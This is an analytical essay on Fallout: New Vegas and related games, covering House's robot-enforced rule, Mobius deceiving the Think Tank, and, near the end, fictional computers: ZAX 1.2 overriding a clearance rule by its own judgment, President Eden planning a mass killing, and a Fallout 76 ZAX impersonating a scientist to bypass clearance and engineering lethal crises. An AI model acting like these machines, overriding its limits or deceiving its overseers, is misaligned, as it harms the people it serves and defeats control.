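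The war forecast is weak evidence for the rest of the plan. House was predicting something he couldn't influence, and he only had to be right once. To run a society for a century, he would have to keep adjusting as people reacted to him, which he does less well. He thought of Benny as a possible protégé, and Benny robbed him with the help of one of House's own robots. If the Courier has antagonised the NCR too much to be of use, House complains that he now has to "wait and see" what happens, which he finds "grotesque", though governing for a century would often require it.

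*The Didactic Potential in Science Fiction Video Games* (Nielsen, 2026), a thesis that treats the factions as exaggerated ideologies, describes House as "technocratic rationalism corrupted by isolation". Nielsen thinks House's mistake is to believe calculation can replace empathy. This fits Freeside well but the treaty less well, because House understood perfectly what the NCR's leaders feared. He seems to understand people when he needs something from them.

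Gonzalez is more open to the plan than most of House's critics. He says the question is whether House "actually [has] the chops to make it happen", and sees "some indications that he does". In the ending where House wins, the narrator mentions casinos and cold, orderly streets, but no factories or rockets. The first milestone, new industry within twenty years, would be a fair test of the plan, but nobody in New Vegas could replace House if he failed it.

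### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Most autocrats need other people to carry out their orders, and those people may refuse, desert or change sides. House needs far fewer of them because he has Securitrons. "I much prefer working with robots", he says, and Benny's betrayal helps explain why. When he sends Securitrons to kill all of the Kings, there is no officer to question whether the killing is necessary.

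Human conscience is a limited safeguard. The Legion's soldiers are human, and they enslave people on a huge scale. Craig Boone, a former NCR sniper who can travel with the Courier, took part in his army's massacre of Great Khans at Bitter Springs and regretted it only afterwards. Human soldiers often obey terrible orders, but they sometimes refuse, and a ruler who knows this has to be a little careful about what he asks for. House commands robots, so he doesn't have to consider whether his soldiers will refuse.

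Before the final battle, House depends on one person, the Courier. If the Courier won't carry the chip into the bunker under Caesar's camp, the plan stops. The Courier therefore has a veto, as a general might in another country, but can use it only once. After the upgrade, House has an army that can hold the city without anyone's cooperation.

House would still need customers from the NCR after throwing out its army. He wants its president protected from assassins because a martyr would turn its people against him: "Hello, embargo, farewell, tourist economy." This gives the NCR some influence over how he behaves. The people of Freeside have no such influence, because he needs nothing from them.

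### Removing House

On every main route except his own, the Courier has to kill House or disable him by cutting him off from his computers. The independent ending is orderly or anarchic depending on whether part of the larger robot army moves onto the Strip. New Vegas can therefore manage without House, but it needs someone to take over his robots.

The NCR and the Legion can lose a leader more easily. House expects the NCR to outlive its president and seek revenge. If Caesar dies, his chief general takes his place and the Legion can still win the battle. House has no successor, though he has prepared an obituary, *A Tragedy Has Befallen All Mankind*, which the Courier receives after killing him. In cut dialogue described by The Vault, a recording of House would have announced his death in the streets and invited people to collect a copy of the obituary from the nearest Securitron.

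House's sole control of the city also makes him worth attacking. Benny needed only the chip and the mainframe to take the whole city, and the Courier can carry out the plan that he could not. House might fail even without an enemy, as he did when he fell into a coma. It lasted more than half as long as his space plan is meant to take. If he fell into another one, his subjects would depend on the last orders he had given the robots.

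Fiona Schönberg, in *Man, Man Never Changes*, a chapter on the politics of the series, points out that House is the only one of the three faction leaders whom the player loses karma for killing. She takes this, along with the message about a tragedy for all mankind, as a sign that the series is less hostile to capitalism than it appears. The karma loss is real and hard to explain, since the game classes House as morally neutral. But the message is the title of his obituary, and it sounds much more like House's opinion of himself than Obsidian's opinion of him. The narrator calls his rule "despotic" and, if a virtuous Courier removes him, praises the Courier for breaking his "tyranny". Karma is also a clumsy measure, as Nielsen notes, because players lose it even for stealing from slavers.

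### From Howard Hughes to the television series

Gonzalez based House on Howard Hughes, the businessman and aviator who became a recluse and bought up much of Las Vegas in the 1960s. Obsidian had no money for a research trip, so Gonzalez read books about the city. According to PC Gamer, Hughes bought the Desert Inn rather than leave his room there. House's portrait at his old country club copies a 1934 photograph of Hughes in front of an aeroplane. Hughes was also famously afraid of germs, and opening House's chamber exposes House to fatal contamination.

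By 2025 Gonzalez's sense of House had "changed as we've seen the rise of Silicon Valley would-be messiahs", and he said House's pursuit of technological immortality now seemed prescient. He didn't think the comparison was entirely fair to House, since he doubted that Elon Musk could calculate events so precisely. That defence relies on the version of the forecast in which House knew the date to within a few days. Players have made the comparison too, and one modification replaces House with Musk.

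The television series changes House's past and gives him a worse future. In the first season, he attends a secret meeting of executives at which Vault-Tec, the company that built the underground shelters, offers to start the nuclear war itself. Schönberg quotes his reaction: "There's a lot of earning potential with the end of the world." The second season, shown from December 2025 to early 2026, keeps his mathematical forecast, though he no longer has to rely on mathematics alone because he attended that meeting. In an exchange quoted by Nerdist's *Is the Birth of Cooper Howard's Daughter the Reason Why the Bombs Drop on FALLOUT?*, he gives the date as 5:17 a.m. on 14 April 2065.

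By 2296, when the series is mainly set, House's systems are offline and nearly all his Securitrons are broken or disabled. Deathclaws, giant mutant reptiles, have taken over the Strip, while Freeside, the part of the city he left to fend for itself, is still thriving. In the seventh episode, a gunslinger called the Ghoul restores the tower's power and wakes him. In the finale, House comes close to saying what his critics on the forum had said for years. He says he was off "by just a smidge" in predicting the end of the world, but that in controlling the future he was "wholly outclassed by an invisible adversary", meaning the Enclave, a remnant of the old American government.

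House is back on his screen at the end of the finale, but it is less clear what he is now. Fallout Wiki describes what the Ghoul woke as a "preserved digitized consciousness" and "a version of the CEO", which leaves open whether the man in the chamber is still alive. If House has become software, the show's characters may find him much harder to get rid of than the Courier did.

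## Old World Blues: dangerous minds contained by deception

The Think Tank, the scientists of the 2011 add-on Old World Blues, are brilliant and have almost no scruples. Unlike House, who wants to rule people, they mostly want to experiment on them. When the Courier arrives at Big MT, the scientists are still there mainly because of a fence and a former colleague's lies.

### The missing brain

A crashed satellite at an old drive-in cinema teleports the Courier to Big MT, where the Think Tank's machines remove the Courier's brain, heart and spine and install mechanical replacements. This normally turns people into lobotomites, mindless wanderers who attack on sight. The Courier stays lucid because of the head wound from Benny's bullets. In dialogue collected on The Vault's *Doctor Mobius*, Mobius explains that the wound was "in just the right place". The automatic surgeon changed its programming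 to deal with it, and the extraction worked.

The brain then goes missing. Doctor Klein, who runs the Think Tank, sends the Courier to collect an antenna, a stealth suit and a sonic emitter to use against Doctor Mobius, who has the brain. Mobius broadcasts threats from a place he calls the Forbidden Zone and commands an army of robotic scorpions. Doctor Borous, one of Klein's colleagues, believes the scorpions roam the crater looking for "intelligence to devour".

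In person, Mobius is friendly, forgetful and full of drugs. He used to belong to the Think Tank and is trying to stop its other members from leaving. He took the brain because it holds the knowledge of a successful extraction, which the Think Tank could use to reverse the operation and put their own brains into bodies.

### How Mobius keeps his colleagues in

Mobius's first barrier is the Radar Fence, which repels disembodied brains. Borous thinks he built it himself to keep out communists. Mobius didn't expect it to hold forever, because the others "keep testing things" and would eventually have disarmed it.

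He therefore altered their minds as well, reprogramming their clocks and mapping software so that they lost track of history and forgot the outside world. "This is now their world, here, Big MT," he says. To tie up their processors, he also gave them new names that form part of a "recursion loop", a process that keeps returning to its start. A Courier who notices the pattern can get him to admit this. Doctor 0's name is a circle, Doctor 8's is an infinity sign on its side, and Borous comes from the ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail. Klein and Mobius share their names with mathematical surfaces that loop back on themselves.

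The threats are the last part of the scheme. Mobius says his broadcast is "designed to instill... and install... fear", and that along with the fear it carries other data that influences the scientists' decisions. He needs them frightened because he left their intelligence alone ("That, I didn't change"), and without a distraction they would work out, or "de-deuce", what he had done to them.

Mobius also edited his own memory. The Vault says he did so out of disgust at how he had treated his friends, but that seems to be the wiki's inference. In the dialogue it quotes, he remembers the reprogramming only when the Courier says the word "trap". He finds the word "rather harsh" and calls what he did "a merciful lobotomy".

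### Why the containment is failing

Mobius changed what his colleagues believe but left them curious, so anyone from outside threatens the deception. Elijah, a renegade from the Brotherhood of Steel, came for weapons and wrecked the railway on his way out. Ulysses, who had refused to carry the platinum chip, did more harm by talking. He showed the scientists the flag of the old United States, and by Mobius's account "it made them remember". They also told him things they should have kept secret.

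The Courier is even worse, because they come from outside and prove that a brain can survive the operation. Mobius compares the Think Tank's discovery to "Bacteria, finally able to see its host."

Mobius's plan is hard to defend. He took the brain out of the Think Tank's reach, but his broadcast also gave them the idea of fetching the antenna, the suit and the emitter, the devices needed to put a brain back into a body. The Courier can use them to leave intact, but the Think Tank could use them too. The plan works only if the Courier, whom Mobius has never met, turns against the Think Tank that sent them.

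Mobius may not have planned this carefully. When the Courier suggests that Mobius built the scorpions and made the threats to keep the others occupied, he answers, "Did I? Maybe I did." He suspects he has other plans in reserve, probably lethal ones, but says he may have coded himself to forget them. Nobody else knows how the containment works, so it has been weakening along with his memory.

### What the Courier can do

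According to *Old World Blues (quest)*, a fan guide to the final mission, the Courier has to get past a giant robotic scorpion, by force or by hacking, and can then either kill Mobius or talk to him. The Courier next argues with their own brain, which may prefer to stay in its tank. Finally, the Courier returns to the Think Tank and either kills all five scientists or persuades Klein not to leave.

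Persuading him takes a high Speech skill and either Medicine or Science at an expert level. A less skilled Courier can win over Klein's colleagues beforehand by helping them with their personal troubles. *Doctor 0*, a wiki page on the scientist, describes how he will side with the Courier in return for help with his name. (The quest guide says the Courier must help all four colleagues, while Fallout Wiki counts three votes as enough.)

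Mobius recommends appealing to whatever the scientists have forgotten, such as friendship and "the thrill of discovery". If that fails, "you can always make them succumb to fear". He suggests telling them that he is alive and that he and the Courier agree on a few things, then adds, "Or, you could kill me and lie about it." The Courier can even end the crisis peacefully with another deception. According to Fallout Wiki's *Doctor Klein*, if the Courier pretends to be Mobius, Klein will accept the Courier as a partner and work for him.

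### Science without ethics, or science without a good keeper

*In Old World Blues, Science has Outpaced Ethics* (Matthew Stewart, 2011) describes the Think Tank as people who gave up their moral qualms to pursue knowledge. Stewart's evidence includes the lobotomites, a gun controlled by a dog's brain, and the cazadores, which are giant venomous insects. He builds his essay on a line from the add-on's introduction about problems outpacing solutions, and compares science to crossing a mountain range where every summit reveals a dozen more. But in the introduction, the line describes scientists trying to win a war, so the problems that multiplied were largely military.

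The closing narration supports the other reading. If the Courier has good or neutral karma, Mobius says the Courier kept Big MT's discoveries safe "until they were needed to help others", and the final slides refer to "New World Hope". Chris Avellone, who led the add-on's writing, took a similar view in a 2011 GameBanshee interview. He said these technologies could have saved the world with "a better guiding hand", and that the fault lay in "the thought behind it".

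Stewart's conclusion is close to Avellone's. After describing one horror after another, he calls science "benign" and compares it to a gun, which can feed a family or kill everyone in sight. He and Avellone differ mainly in how much they expect from a better owner. The gun comparison doesn't really fit the cazadores, which escaped and bred in the Mojave without anyone choosing to use them.

The narration also makes Big MT's past sound better than it was. Mobius says that helping others "had always been Big MT's purpose", but the site includes Little Yangtze, a prison camp whose inmates the scientists used in experiments. A responsible keeper would therefore be giving the place a new purpose.

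### Was Mobius right to lie?

The danger was real, since two of Borous's creations, the cazadores and the night stalkers (part coyote, part rattlesnake), had escaped before Mobius acted. According to The Vault, Mobius first took his worries to Klein, and they fell out. Klein remembers the quarrel but says it does not count as an argument "if one is clearly right and the other is clearly wrong", so Mobius probably could not have persuaded him.

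Obsidian also wrote an ending in which the Courier joins the Think Tank and the experiments spread, but cut it from the add-on. Avellone later released the text, which The Vault reproduces. In it, strange blocks crush Goodsprings, the people of Primm vanish, and the scientists remain "confident these experiments were all for the best". The ending suggests that the writers took Mobius's fears seriously.

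If Mobius's only alternative was to kill five people who had been his friends, lying to them was kinder. But he altered their minds without consent because he was sure of his reasons, which is roughly what they do to their captives. His lies also didn't protect visitors to the crater, and the Think Tank went on capturing and lobotomising them, including the Courier.

The deception is defensible as an emergency measure but much harder to defend as a permanent arrangement, because Mobius told nobody and left no way for anyone to end it or take it over. He also never found out whether his colleagues could change. The peaceful ending offers a little evidence that they can, since several of them change their minds once somebody takes an interest in them. But it isn't strong evidence of remorse, because Borous will support the Courier whether the Courier makes him feel guilty about his old dog,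 Gabe, or reassures him.

### A new keeper

If the Think Tank survive, they remain "unaware of the world outside" and repeat their daily routine. The Courier therefore keeps them imprisoned and ignorant, as Mobius did. Doctor Dala, one of the prisoners, narrates this slide and says that if anybody is going to shape the world outside, the Courier has "already called dibs". If the Courier kills them instead, the base broadcasts their last pleas for mercy to warn other clever people to stay away.

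The Courier is a more capable guardian than Mobius, but also a more dangerous one. Mobius tried to keep everything inside the crater, while the Courier gets a teleporter and can carry weapons out whenever they like. A Courier with a karma score below -250 becomes Big MT's "new overlord" and uses its facilities "ruthlessly", but one with a fairly poor record above that threshold still gets the hopeful speech about helping mankind.

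In the worst of the released endings, a cruel Courier leaves their own brain at Big MT, where it outlives the body and begins to wonder whether anything else exists. To find out, it turns the site's weapons on one another. The result is "lost to history, as is much of the Mojave."

Even a well-meaning Courier doesn't control everything. If the Courier completes every test at the X-13 laboratory, the lab's program sends robots into the Mojave to look for the missing stealth suit. They set up a new research centre in the old REPCONN headquarters, where they test and murder intruders. The Courier's guardianship solves the immediate problem the Think Tank poses, but it depends on one person's character and lifespan, and the narration mentions no successor.

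### Muggy and the Toaster

Mobius's other experiments suggest another way to control a mind, by choosing what it wants. His old apartment, the Sink, is full of talking appliances. The wiki page *The Sink* describes it as his test bed for artificial personalities. One machine destroys books because it suspects them of communism, and the washbasin is terrified of germs. A central computer can switch the personalities off, which a reviewer for the student newspaper eCorsair considered fortunate.

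Muggy, a tiny Securitron that Doctor 0 built to mock House, understands why he craves coffee cups. "Of course I'm obsessed! They made me this way!" he says in lines quoted by Fallout Wiki. "They programmed me to know that, too!" The scientists stopped drinking coffee after they became brains in jars, so they no longer give him any way to satisfy the craving.

Yes Man has to obey whoever is speaking to him, but he can still dislike the order. Muggy's compulsion is part of what he wants, and knowing where it came from doesn't free him from it. If Mobius had rewritten the Think Tank's desires in this way, he might not have needed the scorpions, but he would have done something worse to his friends than hide a map from them. Muggy shows how miserable the result can be, although an upgrade that Mobius designed lets him make useful supplies, which he finds fulfilling. In one ending he happily tidies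 the scientists' old kitchens, except for Doctor 0's, which he leaves dirty out of spite.

The Toaster wants to destroy everything. In a speech quoted by Fallout Wiki, it calls a toaster "just a death ray with a smaller power supply" and promises to burn the world once it can tap into the main reactors. Nobody has to deceive it, because it is stuck on a table without enough electricity. If the Courier's karma isn't bad, the other appliances eventually lose patience and drop it in a bathtub. If the Courier is cruel, it learns new ways to kill and builds a shrine out of gutted toasters. Limiting its power works better than Mobius's lies did, since the Toaster can know about the limit and still be unable to do anything, but somebody has to keep it away from the reactors.

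### The ZAX computers

Other *Fallout* games feature attempts to contain dangerous minds with safeguards and honest argument, most notably with the ZAX computers. Fallout Wiki lists ZAX units in *Fallout* and *Fallout 3* and one in *Fallout 76*, but none at Big MT.

ZAX 1.2, in the first *Fallout*, runs a military research centre ruined by a nuclear strike. Its writer, Jesse Heinig, later called it "kind of an 'anti-Skynet'", referring to the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. In comments quoted on the wiki page *ZAX 1.2*, he said its designers gave it "rigorous safeguards" against hurting its researchers or trying to take over the world. They also made it introduce errors into its own thinking, except in certain functions, so that it would learn from varied experience.

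The game offers only a limited test of those safeguards. ZAX can talk and switch off the base's robots, but it is damaged and compares its condition to being an amputee. It first refuses to discuss one level of the base with a visitor who lacks clearance, then reasons that the base has probably been destroyed and that "security concerns are now irrelevant". This is harmless and probably correct, but it means ZAX can set aside a rule by deciding that the reason for it no longer applies. ZAX had also helped the military study the Forced Evolution Virus, so a machine that was safe for its researchers still contributed to dangerous research.

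President Eden, the ZAX in *Fallout 3*, has much greater ambitions. He began as a computer for storing data and running a government bunker, and built a personality by studying American presidents. He asks the player to put a virus into a water purifier that would kill every mutated creature in the region, including most of the people. The player can argue that a computer nobody elected has no right to be president. As *From Deep Blue to Blade Runner* recounts, Eden replies that he is infallible, and when asked how he knows, he says his programming tells him so. When the player points out that this is circular, Eden agrees to shut down and destroy the base.

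The player defeats Eden by the opposite of Mobius's method, telling him something true about himself. This would be a poor thing to rely on, though, because nobody designed Eden to give way to a good argument, and he concedes only after planning a massacre. ZAX 1.2 already knows that it can make mistakes, which seems a much better starting point.

*From Deep Blue to Blade Runner* doesn't cover *New Vegas*, but it uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of three ways an AI could come to have humanlike motives. Designers can build them in, the AI can inherit them from a human mind it copies, or it can develop them because they help with almost any goal. Muggy is a clear case of the first. The study places Eden in the third group because his desire for knowledge grew out of his work with data.

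The ZAX in *Fallout 76* shows how badly a machine's motive can turn out even when its makers chose that motive. They told it to find a better way to select the leader of Vault 51, an underground shelter. It lacked the clearance to obtain a suit of powered armour, so it impersonated a senior scientist. It then engineered crises to see who would emerge as leader, which eventually killed all but one of the residents. Mobius also manufactured a threat to steer people's behaviour, but he did it to keep them from hurting anyone else.
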